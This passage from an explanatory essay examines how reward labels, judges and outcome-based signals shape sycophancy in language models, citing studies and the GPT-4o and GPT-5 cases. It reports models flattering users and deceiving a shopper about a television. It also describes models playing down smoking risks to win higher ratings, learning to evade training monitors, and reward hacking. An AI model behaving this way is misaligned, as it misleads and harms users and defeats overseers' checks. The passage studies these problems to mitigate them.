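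Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the filter, including one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples, and none was clearly best. The judge could still detect encouragement of drug use, but it often missed subtler steering. The conversations it missed stayed in the training data, and the model learned from them.

These experiments used small models, simulated users and a judge that is weak by current standards. The GPT-4o update shows a milder version of the problem with real people. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's prepared tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI changed several things at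 once, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings alone.

### Does training against one form reach the others?

OpenAI then made sycophancy itself a unit. In training GPT-5, a grader scored replies for sycophancy, and the score became part of the reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early trials with real traffic, the rate of sycophantic replies was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users. This is good evidence that a label can steer a model in ordinary use, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader used in training also produced the real-traffic figures.

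The same document lists emotional dependence as a problem OpenAI was still learning to measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a separate update two months later, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The training against sycophancy had evidently left much of that problem unsolved.

Other research suggests that gains from training carry over more readily to new examples of the same form than to new forms. The training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses quiz questions where the user has added a preference for a wrong answer. Its sycophancy test uses different questions with the same kind of addition, so it can't show whether the model would also stop praising a bad business plan. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that different sycophantic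 behaviours have separable causes inside a model, which would make training against one less likely to reduce the others.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, studied forms of sycophancy that can't be checked against a right answer, using requests for personal advice. The models they tested offered emotional reassurance in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's assumptions in 90%, compared with 60% for people. They then instructed GPT-4o to avoid each form of sycophancy, and its scores improved on all of them. But when they read the replies, they found that the model now challenged users' assumptions only superficially. Reassurance and hedging were easier to fix because they are largely matters of wording.

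Models were also tested on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in half of them. For most models, the most effective fix was to ask the model for direct advice, even if critical.

| Average of eight models | Before | With the best fix |
|---|---|---|
| Excused someone the forum had blamed | 44% | 27% |
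| Blamed someone the forum had excused | 25% | 42% |
| Agreed with the forum overall | 66% | 65% |

The averages include the original scores of two models that no fix improved. The models mostly became harsher, not better at telling who was at fault, though an overseer who counted only undeserved approval would see a large improvement. GPT-4o was an exception, and its overall agreement rose from 72% to 75%.

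A label can also steer a model away from behaviour nobody wanted to discourage. *FIGS* (2026) describes replies written to score as low as possible on a later version of Cheng and colleagues' test. The replies passed that test, but most failed a separate measure of suitable emotional acknowledgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that automatic judges sometimes mistook sympathy for another person in the user's story for flattery of the user. A company that trained against those labels might end up with an assistant that takes neither the user's side nor anyone else's.

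Better examples can prevent some of this. When a user is right, honest agreement looks just like sycophancy, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) included such agreement among the examples its detector was trained not to flag. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) instead changed how the model reasons. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought measured sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. The measure covers only agreement with a user's stated or implied position, which is one form of sycophancy.

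Adding a second judge may help less than expected because judges can miss the same harmful replies. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests a safety judge meant as a training reward. The judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies, and two other classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30. If the errors had been independent, one of those classifiers would have missed only about three of them. Training that rewards whatever the judge passes could therefore push a model towards replies that all three miss. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, though in *hacktrace* (2026) one penalty kept cheating on programming tasks near zero.

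Some sycophancy may also come from stages of training that don't use rewards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Zehr, 2026) traced sycophancy through every major stage of training in three open models. Zehr concludes that developers who want to prevent it should start with the text a model first learns from.

### Steering by outcomes

An overseer could reward a model for what happens to the user afterwards instead of using labels. The advantage is that the reward would not depend on the kind of sentence the model used. A false deadline, a loaded question and a one-sided set of figures would all score badly if they left the user worse off.

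Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why the timing of a rating matters. Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Write U for how well the purchase serves the user:

rating at the time = average of U over what the user expects

rating in hindsight = average of U over what is likely to happen

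In the shopping task, U is −1 if the product lacks something the user needs and 0 if the user buys nothing. If the product is suitable, U is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none, but the assistant falsely says that one model has it. If the user is 90% sure this is true and thinks the price is the best available, the expected value of U at the time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In hindsight, U is −1. An honest answer leads to no purchase, so U is 0 both times. The lie is therefore favoured over the honest answer when training uses ratings given at the time, but not when it uses ratings given in hindsight.

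Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them and showed the results to a simulated user before asking for a rating. They then compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people, who shopped for imaginary products using prepared replies from the trained models.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
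|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both models at first, so a company that measured only immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the second. On general tests beyond shopping, the model trained on outcomes was also more accurate and protected privacy better than the original, but its sycophancy score barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

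Simulation avoids the delay and the need to follow real customers, but it works only when someone can define a good outcome and predict it. Whether a television has 8K resolution is an easy case. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. Nobody can simulate with any confidence whether a year of nightly chats will leave a particular person lonelier.

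Measuring real outcomes has other problems. An investment company would have to wait months to learn how its customers fared, while the assistant went on talking to others. The company would see customers' balances but not their friendships or peace of mind, and asking about those would mean collecting very private information. The results would also depend heavily on luck. If the risky fund doubled, a reward based on returns would reinforce the false deadline along with everything else the assistant said. Even a perfect measure of outcomes would not capture process harm.

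The company could ask customers a month later whether they were glad of their decision. This might be safer than relying on short-term feedback, which OpenAI admitted it had focused on too much (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), but an assistant can influence later feedback too. In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks and persuade more of them to try. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that an AI can get good ratings by changing what people do and come to enjoy. Asking users about their beliefs would have a similar weakness, because people the assistant has misled will often say they are well informed.

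Outcomes may therefore be more useful for checking a model than for training it. A company could train on labels, follow up with a small random group of consenting customers, and keep those results out of the reward. The model would then get no direct reward for influencing what customers report. This protection would weaken if the company tried twenty versions of the assistant and released the one whose customers reported being happiest, because that choice also favors whatever makes people say they are happy.
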